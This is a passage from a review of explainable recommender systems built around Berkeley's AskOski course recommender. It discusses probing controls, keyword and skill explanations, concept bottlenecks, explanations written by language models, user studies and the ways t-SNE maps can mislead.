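| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network is nearly as accurate on the nonsense task, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which part of a model looks more informative. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

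AskOski's word output appears to be a single softmax layer, which makes it most like the linear probe. But with 256 numbers in the hidden state and a vocabulary of 9,102 words, it would have about 2.3 million weights, enough to memorise a lot. Pardos and colleagues don't report a test based on Hewitt and Liang's idea, in which one could give every course a random set of words as its description, retrain the network, and see how well it predicts them. If it did about as well as with the real descriptions, the keywords would show only that the hidden state records which courses the student took. This is a serious possibility if the target is the same semester's words, because the input courses then completely determine the words.

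Some researchers dispute what control tasks measure. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that random labels make the task unnatural. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe that only memorises does best. They prefer to compare how much information about the property the hidden state contains before and after a function alters it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how short a message can convey the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure penalises a probe for wrong answers and for needing a lot of machinery to get the right ones.

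Selectivity seems to mislead in the case of the probing method introduced in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). The method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its result on the real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the same paper had ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a hidden state can't contain what a random task requires. If a word always has the same random label, a probe can predict the label from the word's identity, which the hidden state may well contain. The same applies to courses in AskOski, so a good score on random descriptions would need careful interpretation.

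The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the field, reports later work finding that Pimentel and colleagues' criterion and selectivity are almost equivalent in theory and in practice. Control tasks also remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting AI models, still presents selectivity as the way to judge whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful.

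Researchers have recently adapted the controls to the shortcut that worries them most. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when the researchers transplant them. States from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state comes. One control tests for this by shuffling the labels among states from the same step. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so their predictions relied on more than the state's position.

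For AskOski, the obvious shortcuts are the student's major and year. A third-year chemist will probably get words such as "molecular" whatever their interests. Shuffling the word lists among students with the same major and year and retraining would show whether the keywords contain anything about the individual. If the model predicted the real words no better than the shuffled ones, a list of typical words for each major would be just as useful.

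None of these controls can establish that the recommender uses the information a probe finds. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing, and the studies in the review have mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe's output to adjust a language model's hidden states, which made the model better at matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, so it was evidently using that information. But Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which a property never varied and so couldn't help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it. Deletion experiments have also found that a model may perform almost as well without a property that a probe reads easily. There is even more reason for doubt with AskOski's keywords, because the training rewarded the network for storing information about words whether or not it helped to predict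 courses.

Belinkov also points out that researchers have to choose a property before they can probe for it. In AskOski, the properties were the words in the course catalogue. The network may well have learned that a student prefers courses with a light workload or generous grading, since enrolments would reflect that preference, but it will not appear among the keywords if course descriptions have no words for it.

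### Other ways to attach words and reasons

Researchers had trained a recommender to predict readable labels before 2018. *Ask the GRU* (Bansal, Belanger and McCallum, 2016) recommends scientific papers on CiteULike, a site where researchers save and tag papers. A recurrent network turns a paper's title and abstract into an embedding, which the system uses to predict both who will save the paper and what its tags are. As in AskOski, the training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

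Here the second task improved the recommendations. For papers that nobody had yet saved, Recall@50 rose from 46.16% to 49.76% on one dataset and from 47.59% to 51.22% on the other. Tags help because most users save few papers, so the network has little else to learn from. Predicting tags also requires the network to capture meaning. If an abstract says that a paper is about deep learning and "not LDA" (an older method of text analysis), the network must learn to take the "not" into account to avoid predicting the tag for LDA.

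Bansal and colleagues predicted tags to improve recommendations and didn't propose showing them to users as explanations. Tags that people chose would probably read better than stray catalogue words, though they would describe the paper and not the user. To interpret the recommendations, the researchers instead calculated how strongly the predicted rating would respond to a small change in each word's embedding. For one well-known statistics paper, phrases such as "maximum likelihood" had a strong influence, while punctuation had almost none. A word that has no effect on the rating scores zero, a safeguard that AskOski's keywords lack.

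*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) attaches words to hidden states without changing how the network is trained. Its tool, RNNVis, records how much each number in the hidden state changes when the network reads a given word, and averages the change over every occurrence of that word. If a number moves from 0.1 to 0.5, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from −0.1 to 0.2 after three occurrences of "she", its average response to "she" is 0.3. The words with the largest average responses, positive or negative, label that number.

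Ming and colleagues found that a single word typically changes almost every number in the hidden state, and that each number responds to many words. Labelling the numbers one at a time would therefore produce a long and confusing list. RNNVis instead sorts the numbers and words into matching groups and shows each group of words as a word cloud. One cloud consists mostly of prepositions.

RNNVis is a tool for experts who want to improve language models. Adapting it to AskOski would be awkward, because the network receives a whole semester of courses at once and there is no simple way to tell which of four courses caused a change in the hidden state. RNNVis also shows how inputs affect the hidden state, not how the hidden state affects the output, so it wouldn't show whether a group of numbers in the hidden state matters to the recommendations.

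Bharadhwaj and Joshi (2018), in *Explanations for Temporal Recommendations*, gave up on describing the hidden state. Their LSTM recommends films, and its explanations count how many people with similar tastes rated a film highly and how recently they did so. For each user and film, they define a measure of how explainable the film is:

explainability = sum of the neighbours' ratings / (number of neighbours × highest rating among them)

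If two of a user's four neighbours gave a film 5 and 4 stars and the other two haven't rated it, the film's explainability for that user is (5 + 4) / (4 × 5) = 0.45. A film that none of the neighbours has rated scores 0. During training, a penalty pulls the user's vector and the film's vector closer together when the film is more explainable for that user. If two films are otherwise equally suitable, the system will recommend the more explainable one.

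This changes the recommendations to suit the explanations, whereas AskOski adds keywords to recommendations that stay much the same. Accuracy on Netflix ratings didn't suffer, with a typical error of 0.919 stars, against 0.922 for a similar network without the penalty. But Bharadhwaj and Joshi acknowledge that their explanation differs from the core algorithm. A film can have high ratings from neighbours and still be recommended because of something else in the hidden state, so the explanation is a justification. They also didn't test it on people, and a chart of neighbours' ratings was the format that led readers to overrate books in Bilgic and Mooney's experiment.

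### Sending the recommendation through named concepts

A more radical solution is to let the recommender use only what the user can read. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer of the network consists of named concepts. The first part of the model estimates how strongly each concept applies, and the second part makes the prediction from those estimates alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes how a person can correct the estimates before the second part uses them. If a model for diagnosing skin cancer detects dots in an image of unmarked skin, a doctor can set that concept to zero, and the second part recalculates the diagnosis with the corrected value.

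In a course recommender, the concepts might be "logic", "market" and "molecule", with estimates of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. If the score for microeconomics is twice the estimate for "market", it is 0.5. A student who sets "market" to zero reduces that score to zero. As in the toy example, the top keyword could still change without moving any recommendation if every course had a weight of zero for "market". But anyone could see those zeros and stop showing the concept.

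*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that bottlenecks can leak. The estimates are numbers with many decimal places, and the network may learn to encode other information in small differences between them. If 0.61 and 0.64 for "logic" came to distinguish students who prefer morning classes from those who don't, the label would no longer describe everything the estimate encodes.

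Some recent recommenders apply the idea more loosely. In *Audio Prototypical Network For Controllable Music Recommendation*, Öncel, Penaloza and colleagues (2025) describe listeners by how closely their tastes match a set of prototypes, each standing for a musical quality, and let them adjust the result. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) keep the original recommender and learn readable features that must preserve its predictions.

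Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, use a written profile as the bottleneck. One AI model describes each item from its image, audio or film trailer, without seeing its title. A language model then combines the descriptions of everything a user has chosen into a profile. A text encoder turns the profile into 1,024 numbers, which the system uses to rank the catalogue. The encoder first learns to predict the tags of the user's items from the profile. This task is much like AskOski's word prediction, but here the readable text is the recommender's input rather than a by-product.

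Passing everything through a short text reduces accuracy. The researchers compared each of seven conventional recommenders with a version that relied on the profile. NDCG fell by 3% to 6% for films, 3% to 18% for clothes and 9% to 32% for music. They conclude that the method doesn't significantly harm performance. That is fair for films but hard to accept for music, where the most accurate systems lost nearly a third of their score. Perhaps a paragraph can't hold enough information about someone's taste in music.

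A readable profile could contain information that the ranking ignores, so Öncel, Jeong and colleagues tested for this. They had a language model remove every reference to one genre from a user's profile, or add a single mention of a new one, and then counted the films of that genre in the top twenty. Removing a genre reduced its share considerably, and adding one generally increased it, though by much less for some genres than for others. The effects were larger than in TEARS, the system that mixes a text summary with a user's ratings. Drama's share was hard to change in either direction, probably because about half of the films in the catalogue carry that label.

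Users might also want to state a dislike, but this worked only with suitable training. When the researchers changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", a system trained only on positive profiles didn't consistently recommend fewer horror films. A second version, trained on profiles that also described films people had rated poorly, did. Even when recommendations depend entirely on a profile, the system may not act correctly on a sentence that any reader would understand.

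The system can also bypass the text for users with a known history by replacing the profile's embedding with one calculated from the items they chose, which the researchers say makes the recommendations more accurate. A service that switched to this mode could still display the profile, but the profile would no longer determine its recommendations. Instagram's editable interests are a compromise, since Guo and colleagues added them to the existing rankers without making every recommendation depend on them.

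## Keyword and skill explanations tested with students

When Berkeley researchers tested keyword explanations with students, they took the words from course descriptions, not from the recommender's hidden state.

### Keywords from courses already taken

A recommender is especially useful when it suggests a good course that a student wouldn't have found alone, but she may struggle to judge the suggestion if she knows little about the subject. *Orienting Students to Course Recommendations Using Three Types of Explanation* (Yu, Pardos and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on whether explanations help. The experiment combined two recommenders with three types of explanation, personalised to different degrees. One recommender was based on the content of courses and the other on their context, which presumably means the other courses that students take around them. Students rated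 each course for novelty, unexpectedness and "successfulness", meaning their intention to enrol.

Yu and colleagues found that explaining a new course with keywords from courses the student had already taken increased serendipity, which they define as unexpectedness plus successfulness. For example, a chemistry student recommended a materials science course might see "polymer" and "kinetics" and realise that she already knows part of the subject. Chau and colleagues, who built on this work, report that average ratings rose on every outcome measure.

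Serendipity scores are hard to interpret on their own. A course that gets 5 for surprise and 2 for interest has the same total as one that gets 2 and 5, though the student is much more likely to take the second. The experiment also allowed up to 24 comparisons (two recommenders, three explanations and four outcomes, counting serendipity), and about one would look significant by chance even if explanations did nothing. Yu and colleagues report several significant results, so chance probably doesn't account for all of them.

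It is unclear how many students these results are based on. The abstract gives the number as 67, but Chau and colleagues refer to 46 participants in "the first study", apparently the same experiment, and don't explain the difference. The researchers may have excluded some students, or the smaller number may cover only some of the conditions.

### From single words to skills

Chau and colleagues thought phrases would work better than single words, which can match by accident. For example, a course description might mention "differential privacy", a way of publishing statistics without exposing individuals. A program that matches single words might then list "differential" as something a student had already met in a course on differential equations.

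Their software therefore extracts whole phrases, which they call skills, although many are topics. A neural network labels each word in a description as the start of a key phrase, the continuation of one, or neither. In "an introduction to differential privacy", it should label "differential" as a start, "privacy" as a continuation and the other three words as neither.

The researchers trained 12 models on a textbook, scientific abstracts and Wikipedia articles, then combined their outputs, to avoid labelling thousands of course descriptions by hand. In a test on 50 descriptions, 75.8% of the phrases the combined system extracted were correct, and it found 62.5% of the phrases it should have. No single model found more than 31.3%. Two doctoral students also checked the phrases from a sample of computing courses, and each accepted about 90% of them. The training texts came mostly from computing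 too, so the system may well do worse on the literature or history courses that AskOski also recommends.

AskOski then sorts the skills of a recommended course into two lists:

learned skills = S_t ∩ (∪ S_c)

new skills = S_t − (∪ S_c)

S_t is the set of skills in the recommended course's description, and ∪ S_c is the set of skills in the descriptions of all the courses the student has taken. The first list contains the skills in both sets, and the second contains the rest of the recommended course's skills.

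Suppose a student's past courses cover linear regression, the k-means algorithm and recursion, and AskOski recommends a course on linear regression, k-means clustering and differential privacy. The software turns each phrase into an embedding of 768 numbers and treats two phrases as the same skill if their cosine similarity is above 0.85. If the two k-means phrases have a similarity of 0.92, k-means clustering is listed with linear regression as a skill the student has already learned. Exact matching would miss this because the phrases differ. Differential privacy is listed as a new skill if its highest similarity to any phrase from the past courses is only 0.40.

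Chau and colleagues chose the 0.85 threshold after experimenting with the embeddings, and say that other applications might need a different one. Any such threshold is abrupt, so the system tells the student that she has learned something if the match is 0.86, but that it is new to her if the match is 0.84.

The extractor can also make a skill look new by missing it in the description of a past course. At the measured miss rate, this would happen more than a third of the time for a skill that appears in just one past course, assuming that misses in different descriptions are independent. The formula also treats skills as "learned" based only on whether the student took a course, not how well she did in it.

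### What 53 students thought of the recommendations

Chau and colleagues tested the lists on 53 Berkeley undergraduates who had completed at least two semesters. PLAN-BERT, retrained on enrolments up to autumn 2022, gave each student five recommendations from five different departments. The researchers randomly assigned 28 students to see up to seven skills they had already learned and up to seven new ones with each course, and 25 to see no explanation. Both groups could read the full catalogue description, so the lists mainly added a comparison with the student's own past courses.

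Students rated their agreement with statements about each course from 1 to 5. Serendipity here is the average of interest and surprise.

| Measure | With skills | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in taking the course | 2.78 | 2.80 | 0.91 |
| Surprised by the recommendation | 3.39 | 3.40 | 0.94 |
| Had never heard of the course | 3.44 | 3.65 | 0.37 |
| Serendipity | 3.08 | 3.10 | 0.88 |

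Explanations made almost no difference to the averages, and neither group was very interested in the courses. But the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.40 to +0.36 points for the effect on interest. Based on the same statistics, a study would need roughly 300 students to have a good chance of detecting a rise of 0.22 points.

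Chau and colleagues found that same rise for courses that students considered highly unexpected. They write in their introduction that explanations "significantly increased interest" in such courses, but their analysis gives a p-value of 0.304. If explanations had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 30% of the time. For courses that students found unsurprising, interest was 0.234 points lower with explanations, which wasn't significant either (p = 0.445). Students rated their surprise after seeing the explanation, which could have changed which courses they counted as unexpected. So although the researchers assigned the explanations at random, the comparison within each group of courses isn't purely random.

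Students who saw the lists were mildly positive about them. Their average rating was 3.46 for whether the explanation helped them determine how interested they were, and 3.04 for whether it helped them understand how the course related to their field. The paper reports 265 responses to each statement, although the 28 students who saw explanations could have given at most 140.

### Fewer neutral answers

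Among the 15 students who had not declared a major, those without explanations chose "neutral" in 36.7% of their answers, compared with 16.3% for those who saw the skill lists (p = 0.0006). Students with a declared major showed no significant difference. Chau and colleagues had expected explanations to help undeclared students more, because these students have more courses open to them and probably know less about them. They interpret the lower share of neutral answers as a sign of greater confidence.

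The percentages come from only 15 undeclared students, six who had no explanations and nine who did. Each student gave 15 answers, three for each of five courses, so the percentages represent 33 neutral answers out of 90 in the first group and 22 out of 135 in the second. A single student who chose "neutral" every time would account for nearly 17 percentage points in the smaller group, most of the 20-point gap.

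The totals also combine answers to three questions, only one of which was about whether the student wanted to take the course. On that question alone, the gap was still about 20 points, but the p-value was 0.06. Later in the same paragraph, the paper gives a p-value of 0.01 for this question without making clear how the two analyses differ.

Even if the effect is real, fewer neutral answers don't necessarily mean better decisions. A student may choose "neutral" because she can't tell whether a course would suit her, or because she can tell and is lukewarm about it. An explanation might help in the first case, but counting neutral answers doesn't separate the two. It also treats every firm answer as an improvement. Suppose a student would rate a course 4 after taking it. Without an explanation, she rates her interest as a neutral 3. With one, a list of unfamiliar skills puts her off and she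 answers 1, which is firmer but further from the rating she would give after taking the course.

Bilgic and Mooney's method, which compares people's ratings before and after they try an item, would address this directly, though each test would take a semester. Chau and colleagues suggest tracking enrolments, since students may say they like a course and never take it. They note that this raises privacy concerns, and that timetable clashes and full classes also affect who enrols. Enrolment would also show only that an explanation had persuaded someone. Grades, withdrawals and students' opinions at the end of the semester would be better evidence of whether they had chosen well.

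### Lists that would fit any recommender

The skill lists are justifications, because nothing in the two formulas comes from PLAN-BERT. The software needs only the descriptions of the recommended course and the student's past courses. If AskOski replaced the transformer with a program that picked courses at random, it would produce the same lists for the same student and course.

The lists also leave out factors that affect the recommendations. PLAN-BERT uses the student's major, so two students with identical course histories but different majors could get different suggestions. If both got the same course, they would see identical explanations. The system also recommends only one course per department, so a course may reach the top five because the system skipped several higher-ranked courses from a department already on the list. The student sees only which of the course's skills are familiar.

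Keywords from the hidden state at least depend on the network's calculations, although they may not influence its recommendations. The advantage of the skill lists is that students can check them. A student who sees "linear regression" among her learned skills can look for it in the descriptions of courses she has taken.

### Explanations judged by instructors

Language models can turn the same kind of information into sentences. *Improving Course Recommendation Systems with Explainable AI* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) added such explanations to a course recommender for engineering students at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The recommender is a transformer that uses course descriptions and students' past grades. A separate language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives the same descriptions and grades along with the recommended courses, and explains why each course suits the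 student. It has no access to the recommender's calculations.

The researchers chose six students: two with high grades, two with average grades and two who were struggling. They used each of four prompts to generate explanations for five courses per student, for a total of 120 explanations. Three instructors rated every explanation from 1 to 6. Each prompt in the table differs from the one above it in one way.

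| Prompt | Clarity | Effectiveness | Relevance | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the role of an adviser | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| B: work through smaller questions instead | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| C: also relate the course to the student's record | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| D: use lists of topics instead of learning outcomes | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

Li and colleagues stress the value of detailed course content, but switching to lists of topics added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Asking the model to relate the course to what the student had already done produced the largest improvement on every measure. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that keywords from past courses helped.

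The explanations can sound more certain than the evidence justifies. In one example from prompt D, the model infers that a student can do independent research because they have passed several engineering courses. An instructor who sees only a transcript and some course descriptions can judge whether this inference sounds reasonable, but not whether it is true of the student or affected the recommendation.

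No students rated the explanations, so the effectiveness scores are instructors' guesses about what would help students. The three instructors agreed only moderately about effectiveness, relevance and specificity, and much less about clarity. The most experienced instructor gave lower ratings than the other two. From this, Li and colleagues infer that students, who know even less about the courses, would probably find the explanations helpful. That may be true, but people who know less about a subject are also less likely to notice a weak argument.

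### Larger experiments with films

Two larger experiments tested sentences about films rather than keywords about courses. In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) asked 326 students and staff at a Belgian university to evaluate three recommended films each. Their recommender uses a form of matrix factorization designed to be readable, which describes each person as a mixture of five types of viewer. Each type has a predicted rating for every film. If someone is 70% a type that would give a film 4.5 stars and 30% a type that would give it 3, the predicted rating is 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.05 stars.

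One group saw no explanation. The other three read explanations that a language model had written from the recommender's calculations, from films the person had liked, or from both. The four groups didn't differ significantly in how much they liked the recommended films (p = 0.643). This matches the Berkeley result, from a much larger sample.

People rated the explanations based on films they had liked as slightly more transparent than those based on the recommender's calculations, even though the recommender doesn't directly compare new films with ones a person has liked. This resembles Wardatzky and colleagues' finding that people gave their lowest ratings to explanations drawn from the true path. But the prompt for the explanations based on the calculations included an instruction to the language model not to mention the method or the weights of the viewer types. One resulting explanation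 was that *Forrest Gump* might appeal because it combines an epic, emotional story with historical moments. Readers could learn very little from this about how the system worked, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer a false account to a clear and true one.

Manderlier and colleagues also suggest that explanations may make people more willing to watch a film, but they asked only people who had seen an explanation. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, 2025) randomly assigned 759 people to see no explanation, a generic one, or one that drew on films they had watched. Explanations based on viewing history strengthened people's intention to watch the film more than generic ones did. The experiment didn't measure whether they then watched it.

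## Two-dimensional maps of hidden states

Keywords describe one student at a time. Pardos and colleagues drew a map with a dot for each student to see how AskOski's network placed students relative to one another.

A flat chart has only two axes, so it cannot directly show hidden states of 256 numbers each. Plotting every pair of numbers would take 32,640 charts, which would be hard to read because the individual numbers have no known meaning. Dimensionality reduction replaces each hidden state with a shorter list, usually of two numbers, while preserving some of the relations between them.

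The classic method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points are most spread out and uses the top two as axes. Groups that are far apart in some other direction can overlap on the map. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, give an example with 1,000 points in ten groups whose centres are all equally far apart. PCA represents this example poorly, while t-SNE, the method used for the AskOski map, does much better. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*.

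### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE starts by turning the distances between hidden states into probabilities. If x_i is student i's list of 256 numbers, the probability of student j as a neighbour of student i is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

where ‖x_i − x_j‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists and σ_i controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Suppose a student has three possible neighbours, at distances of 1, 2 and 3. With σ = 1, their probabilities are about 81%, 18% and 1%. With σ = 2, they are 49%, 33% and 18%.

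The analyst sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have, and the program adjusts σ separately for each student to reach it. Students in crowded regions therefore get a small σ, and isolated students get a large one. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, so ten neighbours with a probability of 10% each would give a perplexity of 10. In the example, the perplexity is about 1.7 with σ = 1 and 2.8 with σ = 2. Typical perplexities are between 5 and 50.

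The program then combines the probabilities in the two directions into one value per pair, where n is the number of students:

p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Each student also gets a position y_i in the plane. The matching probabilities there are

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

This formula falls more slowly with distance than the first. At a distance of 3, the first formula's numerator is 0.011 (with σ = 1) and the second's is 0.1. The second doesn't drop to 0.011 until two dots are about 9.4 apart. Students who are moderately far apart in the original space can therefore be much further apart on the map, which reduces the crowding caused by squeezing 256 dimensions into two.

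Finally, the program moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

divergence = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

At each step, dot i moves in proportion to

Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_j − y_i) / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)

If two students are closer neighbours in the original space than on the map, p_ij is larger than q_ij and their dots attract each other. Otherwise they repel each other. The process settles when small moves no longer improve the map, but a different starting arrangement may lead to a different map.

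The divergence penalises separating true neighbours more than it penalises putting two unrelated students side by side. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001 adds about 0.023 to the total. If the values are swapped, the pair's own term is slightly negative, and the only penalty is that less probability is left for other pairs.

UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, also prioritises keeping neighbours together but uses a different measure of the mismatch between the original data and the map. According to *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026), such methods preserve local structure but distort large distances.

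### Berkeley's students on one map

Pardos and colleagues mapped all 6,103 students who started their final year in autumn 2016 and graduated on time. Of these, 4,093 had entered as freshmen and 2,010 had transferred. They ran each student's record through the network, took the hidden state for that autumn, and applied a fast version of t-SNE. They coloured each student's dot by major.

Pardos and colleagues report that Cognitive Science and Psychology lie at the centre of the map. They call these majors the "conceptual linchpins" between a scientific and technical hemisphere and a non-scientific one. Business Administration, Economics, Linguistics and Public Health also lie along the border, and the majors that students often choose before medical school lie between Engineering and Public Health.

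The map is fairly good evidence that the hidden state reflects students' majors, because the hidden state doesn't include the declared major, so any grouping by colour has to come from the courses. This is not very surprising, since chemistry students take chemistry courses. A map of the raw course lists might show the same groups, but the researchers don't make that comparison.

The claim about the centre is much weaker. In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. If ten majors were equally far apart in the original space, none would be more central than the rest. A flat map would still have to put some closer together than others, and could easily put one in the middle. Cognitive science draws on both computing and the humanities, so its position seems right, but that makes it easy to mistake an accident of the layout for a discovery.

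Pardos and colleagues could have tested the claim without a map by checking whether cognitive scientists' nearest neighbours in the full 256 dimensions come from both sides more often than other students' do. They don't report such a test, the perplexity they used, or whether repeated runs gave the same layout.

### Sizes, gaps and groups that can mislead

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on artificial data whose true structure they knew.

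- **Size:** They made one group ten times as spread out as another, and the two looked about the same size on the map. This follows from the method, which adjusts σ to the local density.
- **Distance:** They placed three groups so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per group, a perplexity of 50 showed this well, but lower values made the groups look equally spaced. With 200 points per group, none of the perplexities they tried worked.
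- **Groups:** They drew 500 points at random from a single cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map seemed to show distinct clusters.
- **Repeated runs:** Five runs on a knotted loop gave several different shapes at a perplexity of 2, but nearly identical ones at 50.

A group that appears at the centre of a map is sometimes central in the original data too. In one test, a tight group sat inside a much looser one with the same centre. With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE showed this arrangement correctly but greatly exaggerated the size of the inner group. At 50, the outer group became a ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a real feature of the data.

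Choosing the perplexity carefully doesn't solve all of these problems. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that no perplexity lets the map show how strongly the groups are separated.

Their construction adds the same constant, C, to the squared distance between every pair of points. In the formula for p(j|i), this multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels out. Because the probabilities don't change, the set of possible maps doesn't change either.

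Suppose students in the same group are 1 apart and students in different groups are 3 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 to each makes them 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4. The clearly separate groups become barely distinguishable, and the silhouette score, a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, falls from 0.67 to 0.04. t-SNE can still draw exactly the same picture for both sets of distances.

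Bergam and colleagues did the same with real data on 2,638 cells and got nearly identical maps from the original and a version with much weaker clusters. The exact construction may need almost as many dimensions as there are points, so it doesn't prove that AskOski's 256 numbers could hide such weak groups. But random noise spread over many dimensions has a similar effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. The researchers point out that ignoring this amount may be useful when it is only noise.

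The construction also preserves the order of the distances, so each student keeps the same nearest neighbours. The paper cites earlier proofs that t-SNE separates groups that are sufficiently distinct in the original data. A visible group is therefore some evidence of a real group in the data, but a wide gap around it is not evidence that the group differs greatly from the others.

Unusual students may be hard to spot on a t-SNE map. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, t-SNE placed most of the 50 fraudulent users among the others, while PCA kept them largely separate. t-SNE gives even the most isolated point some neighbours and pulls it towards them. A Berkeley student with a very unusual combination of courses could therefore look like a typical member of the nearest major.

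Even the neighbours on a map are only partly reliable. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that for most patterns of neighbours among a large number of points, no two-dimensional map can keep all neighbours close and all others further away. For example, a cognitive scientist might resemble six students from six fields, none of whom resemble each other. If all six dots lie less than a centimetre from hers, at least two of them must be less than a centimetre from each other, so the map makes two dissimilar students look alike.

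### Maps that users can explore

The AskOski map was made for its designers, who could look for patterns in it and then test them on the original numbers. Students choosing courses are unlikely to do that, and the map is useful to them only if they can find themselves or a familiar course on it. Standard t-SNE also has no formula for adding a new student to a finished map, and running it again may move everyone else.

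Most maps made for users show items rather than people. *CourseQ* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a map of 380 courses at Kyushu University in Japan. The system represents each syllabus as a mixture of topics and uses t-SNE or another method to arrange the courses in two dimensions. Students choose keywords and mark courses they like, and the system highlights the ten courses whose topics are closest to those interests.

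Thirty-two students tried both CourseQ and a plain list that used the same recommendation algorithm. They rated each on a five-point scale.

| Average per student | CourseQ | Plain list |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | 4.06 | 3.69 |
| Explanation and transparency | 3.97 | 3.75 |
| Confidence and trust | 4.34 | 4.15 |
| Ease of use | 4.13 | 4.44 |
| Time spent | 542 seconds | 290 seconds |
| Different courses viewed | 24.0 | 9.4 |

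Students explored much more with CourseQ than with the plain list, and thought its recommendations were more accurate, although both used the same algorithm. However, the plain list also lacked CourseQ's filters, its lists of popular courses by department and its charts of each course's topics, so the map may not have caused these differences. The extra time students spent with CourseQ could reflect interest or difficulty. Six participants complained about the effort of learning the system, and one said a simpler system would be better for someone who already knew what they wanted.

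MovieLandscape lets users change the map as well as look at it. Kunkel, Loepp and Ziegler (2017), in *A 3D Item Space Visualization for Presenting and Manipulating User Preferences*, start with a matrix factorization model that gives each film eight numbers. They arrange the films with multidimensional scaling, which aims to preserve the distances between them, and show a few well-known films as landmarks. The height of the land represents the user's predicted ratings, so hills show where the films the user is predicted to like are.

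Users can raise or lower the land with the mouse. The system treats the new heights as ratings, r, and calculates a new user vector:

user vector = Q⁺ r

Q contains the films' vectors, and its pseudoinverse, Q⁺, gives the user vector whose predictions come closest to the requested heights. The match is usually imperfect because the system can adjust only eight numbers to fit thousands of films. But users can still adjust the model that makes the recommendations, which AskOski's keywords don't let them do.

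In a laboratory study with 32 people, participants rated the system's transparency 3.91 out of 5 after building a landscape from scratch and 3.63 after altering someone else's, but the study had no other system for comparison. A search task better shows what people could read from the map. Everyone found three children's films within three minutes, but only 56% found three films by Quentin Tarantino. Presumably children's films lie closer together than one director's films because they appeal to similar viewers.

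In *A comparative study of item space visualizations for recommender systems*, Kunkel and Ziegler (2023) tested whether a map is better than simpler displays. Their 91 participants explored about 9,000 music artists through a map, an expandable list of genres, or a treemap, which divides the screen into rectangles sized by the number of artists in each genre. The three displays didn't differ much in how transparent the recommendations seemed or how much control people felt.

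People found the map more exciting to use, and they thought its recommendations were more novel than the treemap's. By an objective measure, the recommendations were equally novel in all three versions. Kunkel and Ziegler attribute the perceived difference to a halo effect, in which the novelty of the display made the music seem more novel too.

The high transparency ratings that participants gave the recommendations are also questionable. The recommendations came from Spotify, and Kunkel (2023) acknowledges in *Mental Models, Explanations, Visualizations* that the researchers had no access to the workings of its algorithm. They built the map separately, using genres and musical features. Participants could see where a recommended artist belonged in the world of music, but nothing on the screen could show why Spotify had chosen that artist.

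### Nearby students, different recommendations

If AskOski showed students its map, a student whose dot was among the cognitive scientists could reasonably conclude that the network represents her much as it represents some of them. She couldn't learn from the map why the network suggested a particular linguistics course, because it ranks courses using the full hidden state, not her position on the map.

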